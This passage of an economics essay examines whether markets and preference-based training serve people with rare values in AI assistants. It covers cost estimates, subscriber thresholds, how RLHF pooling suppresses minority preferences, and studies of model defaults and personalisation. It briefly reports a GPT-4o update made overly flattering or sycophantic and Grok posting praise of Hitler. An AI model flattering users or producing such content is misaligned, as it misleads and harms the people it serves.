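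The nearest evidence is which categories grew. Reimers and Waldfogel compare the busiest month of 2025 with the busiest month of 2022:

| Category | Growth in monthly releases |
|---|---|
| Travel | 9.1 times |
| Sports and outdoors | 6.9 times |
| Self-help | 5.3 times |
| Romance | 3.1 times |
| Religion and spirituality | 2.3 times |
| LGBTQ+ books | 2.3 times |
| Literature and fiction | 1.3 times |
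| Education and teaching | 0.9 times |

Practical non-fiction, which AI can write from plentiful existing material, grew fastest. The two categories in the table most closely connected with minority identities and beliefs grew more slowly than the market as a whole, and LGBTQ+ books had one of the lowest shares of AI text. This suggests that supply grew fastest where writing was easiest to automate, which is not necessarily where readers were worst served.

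But the categories are too broad to show whether small audiences gained. "Religion and spirituality" covers both a bestselling Christian devotional and a guide to Jain cooking, and "travel" includes guides to places that no publisher would have covered. A guidebook for the few hundred people a year who visit some remote island is the kind of book that cheap production ought to supply, provided it is accurate. To find out, someone would have to look at what the new books are about and whether the people who wanted them were satisfied.

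### What stays scarce

Books have become cheap to make, but the top 200 in each category have not improved, so very good books must still be expensive to make. A neglected group may therefore get a mediocre first book on some subject. This could still be a large gain for them, since a mediocre book where there was none may matter more than an eleventh good thriller.

Readers also have to find the books that suit them. Reimers and Waldfogel found one author whose 456 books in their eight narrow categories had 37 ratings in total. Conversable Economist's *How is AI affecting the quantity and quality of new books* (2026) concludes that more choice among middling books is a modest gain if readers can easily ignore the bad ones. Most readers probably can, because they can rely on other people's star ratings, which Reimers and Waldfogel suggest help readers sort good books from bad.

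Ratings are much less useful to a preference minority. A book for forty people will have few ratings, if any, and some will come from readers who bought it by mistake. Someone searching for a book on keeping ants out of the house without killing them may have to look past hundreds of books on pest control, including some that mention "humane" methods on the cover but recommend poison inside. She also cannot easily tell how a book was written. Amazon requires authors to tell it when a book contains AI-generated text but does not tell customers, and Chakrabarty and colleagues note that the short previews make it hard to judge.

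This problem would be worse for sellers of specialised AI assistants. A reader can discover that a book recommends poison by reading the right page, but an assistant sold as respecting her values may do so in the ten conversations she tries and fail in the eleventh. If George and Peukert are right about news, a person who knows nobody else with her values is also the least likely to have a friend who can recommend an assistant.

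## What it costs to offer an assistant with different values

Much of the spending on any assistant pays for things that all its users want, such as good grammar and help with spreadsheets. The rest must be spent again for each set of values, and it determines how small a group can be and still get its own assistant. A cheap ebook can break even with 17 readers, but an assistant for people who will not kill insects might need a few hundred subscribers or several million, depending on how much of it the seller builds.

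### Training the base model

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model that xAI released in 2025, cost $490 million. Epoch AI multiplied 246 million hours of computing time on Nvidia H100 chips by a rental price of about $2 an hour. The number of hours is uncertain because xAI's public statements were vague, and the estimate leaves out staff costs.

The training run that produces a finished model is only the last step in developing it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that such runs took less than half of what three companies spent on research computing. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models the companies never released. Two of the three are small Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public.

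| Company | Period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

These final runs include post-training, and MiniMax's include a video model.

All of an assistant's users share the cost of training its base model, so this cost is an obstacle only for a group that needs its own base model, perhaps because existing ones work poorly in its language.

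### Costs that return with each set of values

Post-training can be cheap. The Chinese company DeepSeek attributed only about $10,000 of the $5.6 million computing cost of its V3 model to post-training. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib 2026) cites a report that DeepSeek's best-known model cost $294,000 to train. That sum covers only the further training that turned V3's base model into the reasoning model R1, so it is a better guide to the cost of post-training than of building a model from scratch.

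The leading companies now spend far more on this stage, because it includes long practice on mathematics and programming problems with answers that a computer can check. But people with different values want the same programming skill. A company can therefore pay for this practice once and adjust the assistant's values afterwards, if doing so doesn't damage its skills.

The adjustment needs preference data, which the company gets by paying people to compare answers. If a comparison takes three minutes and labour costs $40 an hour, 10,000 comparisons cost $20,000. The company can reuse comparisons about clarity or accuracy for every variant, but for comparisons about values it must first find raters who hold the values of that variant.

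Each variant also needs its own tests. An assistant trained to spare insects might refuse to tell a parent how to treat head lice. Tests for general dangers, such as help with weapons, already exist, but the company should repeat them on every altered model. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the update had made the model too flattering. Goldstein and Salib cite this as a sign that too much training on users' preferences can make a model less useful.

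A variant with its own parameters also needs chips that stay on when nobody is using it. At $2 an hour for each chip, a server with eight H100s costs about $140,000 a year, and a large model may need several servers. Some training methods reduce this cost by storing a variant's changes in a small separate file, so many variants can share one copy of the base model.

Instructions avoid the problem because every variant runs on the same model. They mainly require the writer's time, but the model also has to process them with each message. Goldstein and Salib give OpenAI's August 2025 price for GPT-5 as $1.25 per million input tokens, a token being a word or part of one. At that price, 2,000 tokens of instructions add a quarter of a cent to each message, or $2.50 a year for someone who sends 1,000 messages. Remembered facts about a user cost about the same per token. These marginal costs are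 no higher for a user with rare values than for anyone else.

### How many subscribers would be enough?

Suppose a company charges $20 a month, or $240 a year, for an assistant for people who avoid killing insects. The company could train its own base model, post-train an open-weight model, or write instructions for a model it rents from another company.

Assume that computing takes half the revenue under (a) and (b), which leaves $120 per subscriber. This is roughly Anthropic's proportion in the second quarter of 2026, when *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports computing costs of $5.6 billion on revenue of $11.6 billion. The proportion varies, though. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that answering customers cost 60 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025. Under (c), the owner of the rented model also wants a profit, so assume that computing costs $160, which leaves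 $80.

Route (b) has these assumed yearly fixed costs:

- $20,000 for preference data
- $50,000 for post-training
- $100,000 for testing
- $140,000 for a server
- $400,000 for two employees

These costs total $710,000. Route (a) has the same costs plus the cost of the base model, which the company replaces every year. Route (c) would cost $130,000, assuming $10,000 for writing the instructions, $20,000 for testing and $100,000 for a half-time employee.

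| Route | Yearly fixed cost | Left from each subscriber | Subscribers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Base model as costly as Grok 4 | $490.7 million | $120 | 4.1 million |
| (a) Base model on MiniMax's research budget | $141.7 million | $120 | 1.2 million |
| (a) Base model that copies DeepSeek V3 | $5.7 million | $120 | 48,000 |
| (b) Post-trained open-weight model | $710,000 | $120 | 5,900 |
| (c) Instructions for a rented model | $130,000 | $80 | 1,600 |

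The third row uses Goldstein and Salib's estimate that anyone could now reproduce a model as good as V3 for around $5 million, since DeepSeek has already done the research. This figure excludes the cost of failed attempts, and V3 dates from 2024.

About 100,000 users worldwide share a value held by one user in 10,000. If a tenth of them subscribed, those 10,000 subscriptions could cover the cost of (b) or (c), but not of any version of (a). Someone who held the value and worked unpaid would need only 375 subscribers to offer (c).

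However, these figures leave out the cost of finding customers and of serving people who don't pay. Most ChatGPT users have free accounts, according to Tech Brew. If there were ten free users for every subscriber, each costing $5 a year, the number of subscribers needed would rise to about 10,100 for (b) and 4,300 for (c). The 10,000 subscribers would then be slightly too few to support a post-trained model.

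### A better fit on a weaker model

Even if adapting a model keeps getting cheaper, people with rare values may still get a worse assistant than everyone else, because the leading companies keep spending more on the general model. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of training the most demanding models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and that chips and staff were the largest expenses. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth at a factor of 3.5 a year.

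Epoch AI also reports that the computing used to train leading models grows fivefold each year, while a dollar spent on chips buys 1.49 times as much performance as it did the year before. A company with a fixed budget therefore falls behind the leaders in computing by a factor of about 3.4 each year, or nearly 40 after three years. A small newspaper in Chicago was in a similar position, because rivals with more readers could afford bigger newsrooms.

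Goldstein and Salib point out that models differ much less in ability than in the computing used to train them. Performance rises slowly as training computing grows, so a far cheaper model can be nearly as good. They also cite an estimate that better methods halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance every eight months. They say open-weight models are consistently about as good as the best models of six months earlier.

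Using a model six months behind the best may not matter to someone who wants advice about ants, but it could matter a lot to a programmer. Suppose a user values the best general assistant's help at $400 a year and a slightly older model's at $330, and would pay $50 more for advice that respects her values. A specialised assistant built on the older model is worth $380 to her, so at equal prices she stays with the general one. She might use both, but then she would pay at most $50 a year for the specialised assistant.

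Route (c) lets a small company offer the best model, provided that written instructions can change the model's behaviour enough. But the model's owner can raise the price, forbid some uses or withdraw the model. Route (b) gives the company more control, but it depends on other companies continuing to release good models for free. Several of the leading free models come from China. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, so they have much less revenue to spend on keeping up.

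### Assistants for Catholics, conservatives and Arabic speakers

Some companies already sell assistants to people with particular beliefs or loyalties. Longbeard's Magisterium AI answers questions about Catholicism by looking up and citing church documents. The documents already existed, so using them costs far less than training a base model.

There are political examples of both the cheapest and the most expensive route. In August 2025 Trump Media added a search assistant to its social network, Truth Social, using technology from Perplexity. xAI trained its own models for Grok, which Elon Musk promoted as an alternative to assistants he considered too politically correct. A company that spends $490 million on a model has to sell it to everybody, and xAI does, but Grok still has a small share of the market.

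National assistants often combine a language with local values. Jais, an open-weight model for Arabic and English, came out in 2023 with backing from the Abu Dhabi technology group G42. Its developers trained the first version from scratch because existing models handled Arabic poorly, and instructions could not have fixed that.

These products all have enormous audiences, such as the more than a billion Catholics and hundreds of millions of Arabic speakers, so we can't infer much from them about whether markets will serve values that one person in ten thousand holds. For example, Magisterium AI serves a Catholic who disagrees with the church about insects no better than ChatGPT does.

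### The retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was an older ChatGPT model with a warm and agreeable manner. OpenAI removed it in August 2025 but restored it for paying subscribers after users protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove it again on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

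Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users objected again, partly because they found the newer model cold. OpenAI acknowledged that some subscribers preferred GPT-4o's warmth and used the model to develop creative ideas. It said it had responded by improving the personality of its later models and adding settings for qualities such as warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI was thus replacing a separate model with personalisation.

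The 0.1% figure understates how many people would have liked to keep GPT-4o. Only paying subscribers could choose between models, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026), and most users did not pay. ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users in February, so even 0.1% would be about 900,000 people, or somewhat fewer if OpenAI meant a share of each day's users.

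An independent company could do very well with such an audience. Even 500,000 subscribers at $20 a month would bring in $120 million a year. But OpenAI already had these customers, so it would lose revenue only from those who left. If 5% of the 500,000 cancelled, it would lose $6 million a year, but it would no longer have to run and test an old model. OpenAI said that retiring models let it concentrate on the ones most people use.

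The number of users may not have been OpenAI's only reason for withdrawing GPT-4o. Critics had described a version of the model as agreeable to the point of sycophancy, so OpenAI may have considered the trait some users loved a fault. The case also concerns the assistant's manner more than its values. Still, it shows that a company may withdraw a variant that has far more users than it needs to be viable.

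According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-4o remained available after it left ChatGPT through the API, the service by which other companies rent OpenAI's models. A small company could therefore have sold access to it by route (c) for as long as OpenAI allowed. OpenAI said it had improved GPT-5.1, among other models, in response to GPT-4o's admirers, but GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT less than a month after GPT-4o did.

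### Where the revenue comes from

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of income: consumer subscriptions, sales to businesses, fees from developers who rent its models, and advertising. Anthropic depends much more on businesses, which supplied roughly 80% of its revenue, according to an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) and OpenAI's was $10 billion (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*).

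Advertising is growing fast but still makes up only about 4% to 6% of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI's finance chief said that ChatGPT's advertisements were earning at a rate of $2 billion a year before the holiday season and $3 billion after a spike on Cyber Monday (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). The company's total revenue was running at about $50 billion a year (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026).

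This comes to $2 or $3 a year for each of a billion weekly users, though the figure is higher for those who see advertisements. A subscriber at $20 a month pays $240 a year. At $3 a user, an assistant with 10,000 users would earn $30,000 a year from advertising, and the 2,000 tokens of instructions in the earlier example would cost $25,000, not counting the cost of answering questions. An assistant for a small group will usually need subscribers or donors, unless advertisers will pay more to reach that group, as a maker of humane insect traps might to reach people who refuse to kill ants.

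A company that buys an assistant for 5,000 employees will probably want default behaviour that offends none of them, which favours cautious answers. But developers are business customers too, and without the market that supplies them, a small company couldn't rent a leading model to build an assistant with different values.

### When serving one group drives away another

*Reputational spillover* occurs when a product for one group changes how other customers regard the company that sells it. If a large provider launched an assistant that argues against killing any animal, a meat company that uses the provider's other products might take offence and leave.

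The entry condition then becomes

*n* × (*r* − *c*) ≥ *F* + *L*

where *L* is the profit that the provider loses on its other customers. As Tully reports, Anthropic has 11,900 business customers that each bring in more than $100,000 a year. If half of that is left after computing costs, a company like Anthropic loses at least $50,000 a year when one of them leaves. It would need 417 subscribers at $120 each to make up for it. If ten left because of a post-trained variant, the number of subscribers needed would rise from 5,900 to about 10,100. Even a variant that cost nothing to create might not be worth offering.

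The size of *L* depends on how much other people dislike the values. Few customers would leave because a variant advised sealing cracks instead of poisoning ants, but many might leave over one that defended polygamy or denied women's equality. In July 2025 xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and within days it was praising Hitler in public posts. xAI removed the instruction and apologised. A provider that has seen this happen to a rival may avoid all contentious variants, including harmless ones.

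Markets for AI assistants give unpopular minorities less of the protection that Friedman expected from markets, because an assistant carries its maker's name and anyone can publish a screenshot of its answers. Small companies have fewer other customers to lose, so they may serve groups that large providers avoid. But if they rent their model, its owner may refuse to supply them to protect its own reputation. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't have this problem.

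### Does the industry tend towards monopoly?

A *natural monopoly* is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more. Railways are a traditional example, since a second line between the same towns is expensive and may carry no additional passengers. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has a similar structure. Training a model costs far more than answering a question, so a company's average cost falls as it gains users. Those users also supply data, which could improve the model and attract more users.

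Goldstein and Salib reply that a fixed cost excludes rivals only if it is large compared with the market. They compare a $1 billion training run with the roughly $5 billion a year it costs to answer ChatGPT's users, and with OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of $13 billion. They also think user data has become less important, because models now improve mainly by practising on problems in virtual environments. And since people like different assistants, a single one is unlikely to satisfy everybody.

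Their comparison counts only the training run, so it makes entry look easier than it is. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI's research computing in 2024 cost ten times as much as its final training runs. A company that wanted to take the lead would have to do much of this research itself, while a follower could learn from the leaders and skip some of it. The evidence for such savings is thin, however. MiniMax devoted a larger share of its computing to final runs than OpenAI did, as one would expect of a follower, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's.

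Recent results support Goldstein and Salib's view that no company's lead is secure. OpenAI outsold Anthropic in 2025, but in the second quarter of 2026 its sales were about $6.7 billion and Anthropic's were $11.6 billion, according to Tech Brew. OpenAI also lost $12.3 billion that quarter, a loss few companies could survive. So competition at the top can be fierce but limited to a handful of very well-funded companies.

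Following the leaders is much cheaper, and this matters more for people with rare values because the followers release the open-weight models that route (b) requires. People with rare values would still be worse off if one company came to control the best models. A small company that rents its model can now switch to a competitor if the owner raises the price or objects to its customers' beliefs. Under a monopoly, it would have to use a weaker model or close.

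## How training on pooled preferences treats uncommon values

A small company can adapt a model for people who avoid killing insects, but many of those people will use an unmodified general assistant. Its default behaviour depends partly on how the developer combined raters' judgments of its answers during post-training.

### From comparisons to scores

Suppose a developer wants a model to give good advice about ants in the kitchen. The model writes two answers. Answer A recommends poisoned bait, and answer B recommends sealing the cracks and wiping away the ants' trail. Each rater picks the answer they prefer, and 80% pick A. The developer records the choices but not who made them.

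In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses such choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that gives every answer a score *r*. The formula behind it, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the scores determine how often people choose A:

chance of choosing A = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B))

The developer adjusts the scores until the formula best fits the choices. For the formula to give 80%, A's score must exceed B's by the natural logarithm of 80/20, about 1.39. A real reward model learns from many comparisons at once and can also score answers that nobody has rated.

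The formula suits a single person who wavers between two options. It treats 100 people who each choose A four times in five the same as a group in which 80 people always choose A and 20 never do. In the second case, the minority's view only slightly narrows the gap between the two options' scores.

### How a 20% minority disappears

The developer then trains the assistant to give high-scoring answers. If nothing else mattered, it would learn to give answer A every time. The same would happen if only 51% of raters had preferred A, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this stage. If *β* is the strength of the penalty, the trained model's chance of giving an answer is proportional to

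(its chance before this training) × e^(*r*/*β*)

In the ant example, this multiplies the odds of A against B by 4 to the power 1/*β*. The weaker the penalty, the more strongly the model optimises for the score:

| Penalty *β* | How often the model gives B, if it started at 50% | How often, if it started at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 20% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 5.9% | 0.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.04% |
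| 0.1 | 1 in a million | 1 in 9 million |

The model is sure to reproduce the raters' split, whatever that split is, only if it initially gave both answers the same probability and *β* is exactly 1. That starting point is unusual. When Xiao and colleagues had Llama-2-7B write pairs of answers before this stage, it usually gave one answer a far higher probability than the other. They suspect this is partly because the answers differ in length, and a longer answer is a less likely sequence of words.

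They also tested a training method that follows the raters' proportions more closely, and it reduced their measure of the mismatch by 29% and 41% in two small models. But even a perfect match would do little for someone who doesn't want to kill ants, because the model would recommend sealing the cracks in one answer out of five, regardless of who asked.

### When the minority cares more

Suppose that 80 of every 100 users gain 1 point each from getting A instead of B, while the other 20 gain 10 points each from getting B instead of A:

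| What the assistant does | Majority's gain | Minority's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives A | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Gives A 80% of the time, at random | 64 | 40 | 104 |
| Always gives B | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Gives each user the answer they prefer | 80 | 200 | 280 |

Training on the pooled choices pushes the assistant towards the first row, which has the lowest total. It would do the same if each minority user gained only a tenth of a point, because a rater who picks B doesn't record how much she cares. Advertising-funded television had a similar weakness, since a devoted viewer brought in little more revenue than an indifferent one.

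Choices do reveal something about how strongly people feel if people choose less consistently when they hardly care. If an 80% majority were so indifferent that they picked A only 55% of the time, while the other 20% always picked B, A would win just 44% of comparisons and the reward model would favour B.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out how far this can help. In their model, each person values every answer between 0 and 1, and a single number describes how reliably people act on differences in value. If that number is 10, someone who values one answer 0.1 more than another picks it 73% of the time. At a difference of 0.5, they pick it more than 99% of the time, so a strong preference and a very strong one lead to almost the same choices.

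A proof shows that, at this level of reliability and with one comparison from each person, no training method can guarantee more than about a fifth of the average value that the best single policy would achieve. In the worst case, RLHF achieves about half of that guarantee, and it can do far worse once the developer adds the penalty. These worst-case results give little indication of the typical loss.

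### Pooling as an election

Developers usually compare many possible answers, which makes pooling more like an election with many candidates. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that with enough data the reward model ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that doesn't use a separate reward model, follows the same rule.

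Suppose the developer adds answer C, which says to leave the ants alone. People who like bait rank the answers A, B, C, and everyone else ranks them B, C, A. If 80% like bait, A wins 80% of its comparisons. B wins 20% against A and 100% against C, an average of 60%, so A comes first. But if only 60% like bait, A averages 60% and B averages 70%, so B comes first even though most raters prefer A to B.

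Pooling can therefore favour a compromise over the majority's first choice. In this example, the compromise wins once more than a third of raters dislike bait, which is little help to a group of one in ten thousand. The result also depends on which other options are listed. Without C, the 60% would get bait. They could also get it with C listed, by falsely ranking C above B. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters may have such incentives to misreport their preferences.

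Their example is a company's assistant that helps American students apply to college. Most of the company's customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for students from poor families. Training on their feedback makes the assistant mention the grants less. This slightly improves the answers for most users, but some poorer students may not find out how they could afford college.

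Pooling ranks answers by their average value when people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every answer. Information about grants breaks this condition because it matters a great deal to a few people and hardly at all to the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that in general no method can recover average value from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. They also caution against simply giving more weight to the people who care most, since some of the strongest preferences may be dangerous.

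### Whose views the defaults match

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and compared their answers with those of 60 demographic groups. Other researchers, including Collina and colleagues, have since used the resulting dataset, OpinionQA.

A score of 1 means that a model and a group divide their answers in exactly the same way. If everyone in a group answered "a great deal" on a four-point scale and the model always answered one step lower, the score would be 0.67. By this measure, each of the 60 groups was closer to the American public as a whole than any of the models was.

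OpenAI's base model davinci matched liberal and very conservative Americans equally well, scoring 0.77 with both. A later model trained on human feedback, text-davinci-003, scored 0.72 with liberals and 0.66 with the very conservative. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, the kind of collapse the formula above predicts. Every model matched people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers poorly. OpenAI had reported that almost none of the raters for a related model were over 65.

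These models are long obsolete, and answering a poll differs from giving advice. A model that answers "agree" to a question about pesticides might give excellent help to someone who asks how to keep ants out without harming them. Santurkar and colleagues left open whether their results would apply to ordinary conversation.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied preferences in a setting closer to ordinary use. They wrote 60 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and prepared answers to each that reflected different values. For example, answers ranged from more religious and traditional to more secular, or differed in whether they put security or self-expression first. About 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India then chose the answers they liked best.

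People's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of people had preferences within the models' range or further in the same direction.

The other 59% are a majority, although many of them wanted balanced answers rather than traditional ones. So a shortage of potential users can't explain this default, unless the people who pay for assistants are much more secular than the public.

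Zhang and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that raters can choose only from the answers they are shown. When a model wrote four answers to the same request, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. If a user writes about struggling with a loss and all four answers offer secular comfort, a religious rater cannot record that she would have liked a mention of faith.

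A simple remedy was to ask a model for four answers that represent diverse values. This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%, and training on these more varied sets taught models each kind of value better. But four answers can cover only prominent differences. A request for diverse values might produce a religious answer and a secular one about grief, but never one about sparing ants.

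### How much the choice of raters matters

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when different people do the rating. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five responses about gender on five qualities, giving 27,375 ratings. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did.

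The researchers then trained seven models separately on each group's ratings. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic text than those trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings scored higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. The differences were 3 to 5 percentage points. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned these scores, so the lower scores for emotional awareness don't mean that conservatives would have found those models cold.

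Raters of the same sex, race or political orientation also disagreed a lot about what was toxic. Their agreement was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Hiring raters from every demographic group would therefore not ensure that every common view was represented, let alone every rare one.

The way the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than who had given them:

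| Ratings used in training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating, kept separate | 0.242 |
| The average for each response | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful information. The bottom row is weak evidence for this, because raters disagreed on 85% of the responses, which left this version with little training data. Averaging the ratings also worked almost as well as keeping every one, which suggests that recording how strongly people feel is what matters. A five-point scale also worked better than a choice between two. The researchers measured only toxicity, so these results don't show whether dissenting raters liked the resulting models more.

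### Asking for different values

A poor default matters little to a user who can change it with a sentence. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, told ten models to answer as a person who strongly or slightly held, or rejected, one of 32 values. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed their answers a great deal. Claude 4 Sonnet and Microsoft's Phi-4 changed theirs much less, especially when the instruction was to reject a value such as benevolence. Developers may have intended this, since an assistant that readily drops benevolence could be dangerous.

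Some values were harder to adjust than others. Instructions to express more or less conformity made almost no difference, while models expressed more hedonism when asked but not less. When the instructions combined five values, the one marked as most important dominated the answer, and the values the model was supposed to reject mostly became less prominent rather than being rejected. This matters to people who hold common values in a rare combination.

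All 32 values come from well-known theories of values, duties and rights, so the models' training data probably included plenty about them. Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, come closer to testing rare values. They gave 17 models descriptions of thousands of Reddit communities and asked which of several comments each community would like best. The best model was right 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing, since there were four comments to choose from on average.

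Accuracy was lower for forums with fewer subscribers, as one would expect if models learn less about groups that write less. But part of this drop may come from the test itself, because a comment in a tiny forum may beat another by two or three votes, which makes the "right" answer partly luck. Models also did better when they could read a community's discussions instead of a summary. This suggests that a user with rare values can make up for some of what a model hasn't learned about them by explaining them at length.

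### Guessing a user's values

Most people don't explain their values to an assistant, but one with a memory can try to infer them from details they mention, such as what a user eats in an email she wants help with. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *PersonaMem-v2* with 1,000 invented users. Leading models picked the response that suited the user from four options only 37% to 48% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They did worse when a preference ran against the stereotype of the user's background. A much smaller model trained on this task reached 55%.

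Telling the assistant about a user's background has a different drawback, though it can help the assistant predict the user's values. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models could predict 1,000 people's answers to 55 questions from the World Values Survey. Five of the models predicted better when given details such as each person's age, education and occupation. For GPT-5.1, the average correlation with people's real answers rose from 0.58 to 0.61.

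But GPT-5.1 also placed 81% of people closer to the typical answers of their demographic group than they really were. A randomly chosen member of the same group would be closer to those answers than the person being predicted about 50% of the time. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models gain accuracy by stereotyping.

The 50% benchmark is a little unfair to the models. Suppose nine people in a group answer 3 on a ten-point scale and one answers 9. Someone who knows only their backgrounds should guess 3 every time, because that is right for nine people out of ten. So a forecaster with no other information should stay close to the typical answer. But when an assistant acts on that forecast, the tenth person gets advice meant for the other nine.

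Giving GPT-5.1 a simulated chat instead of a list of attributes reduced the stereotyping. The share of people whose values it predicted to be too close to their group's fell from 81% to 32%. However, the chat didn't help it predict what each person did value, and its predictions were slightly worse than when it had no information about the person.

The results also depend on which cues tell a model who the user is. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared six kinds of cue, including names and explicit statements, and found that the choice of cue could change a study's conclusions about bias. Personalisation can also go too far. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every model tested left out more useful options once the model had information about the user. An assistant that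 remembers a user's concern for insects might fail to mention the most effective treatment when her child has head lice.

### Small languages

People who speak a small language face some of these problems and others. Developers have little text to train on and fewer raters to hire, so answers are likely to be worse on every subject, not only contested ones. Each answer may also cost more, because models tend to split text in less common languages into more tokens. If a language needs three times as many tokens as English, the instructions that cost $2.50 per 1,000 messages in the earlier example would cost $7.50.

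Low use of assistants among a language's speakers would be weak evidence that the assistants serve them badly. Many small languages are spoken mainly in places with low incomes and poor internet access, and either would reduce use even if the answers were perfect. A fair comparison would need speakers of different languages who have similar incomes and internet access, ideally in the same country. High use can mislead too, because a Faroese speaker may write to the assistant in Danish or English.

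Switching languages can change the values in a model's answers as well as their quality. Zhang and colleagues found that models leaned less towards secular values and self-expression in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and that some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi. A traditional Hindi speaker who writes in English to get better answers may therefore get advice that fits her values less well. These languages are all widely spoken, and the pattern may not hold for languages with fewer speakers.

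### Did the market cause these defaults?

A charity or government ministry that trained a model on the same pooled ratings as a company would get much the same default behavior, because pooling works the same way whoever owns the model. A default that suits some people badly is therefore not in itself evidence of a market failure.

Companies that train on similar text with similar methods could produce similar models even if they paid no attention to demand. The similarity of the 21 models is therefore not evidence that companies are pursuing the same majority of users, as two broadcasters might when both show game shows. High fixed costs don't obviously explain the lack of variety either, at least for values as widespread as religious belief, since adding a single instruction made the candidate answers much more varied.

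Gentzkow and Shapiro had better evidence about newspapers because they could compare hundreds of cities and show that slant followed the politics of local readers. Researchers could run a similar test on assistants by checking whether a company's defaults move towards the values of its new customers when it expands into a more religious country. The company would have to keep the same raters and training text to separate the effect of demand from the effects of training.

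## When competition and personalisation reach every user

If a default suits some users badly, a rival could attract them with an assistant that adapts to them. Computer scientists have recently studied whether competition would push providers to adapt their assistants to everyone, including people whose values no provider shares.

### Biased advisers who compete for one user

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) starts with a single user, such as a doctor who can consult several AI models, each backed by a drug company. Every company wants patients to recover, but it also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drugs.

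Something similar could happen with ants. Suppose a user wants to seal a crack in her kitchen and doesn't know whether sealant A or sealant B suits her wall. In fact B does. Provider 1 earns a commission on A, and provider 2 earns one on B. Each outcome is worth this much to each of them:

| What she does | Her benefit | Provider 1's benefit | Provider 2's benefit | Providers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
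| Buys sealant A | 6 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Buys sealant B | 8 | 5 | 11 | 8 |
| Uses poisoned bait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The providers' biases cancel out, so their average benefit equals hers. If her wall suits B but both providers recommend A, provider 2 gets only 3. It could win her over and get 11 by recommending B. If her wall suited A instead, provider 1 would have the same reason to be honest.

More generally, let *u* be her benefit and *U* a provider's benefit. Both depend on what she does and on facts she doesn't know. Collina and colleagues assume that each provider has a weight *w*, which can't be negative, such that

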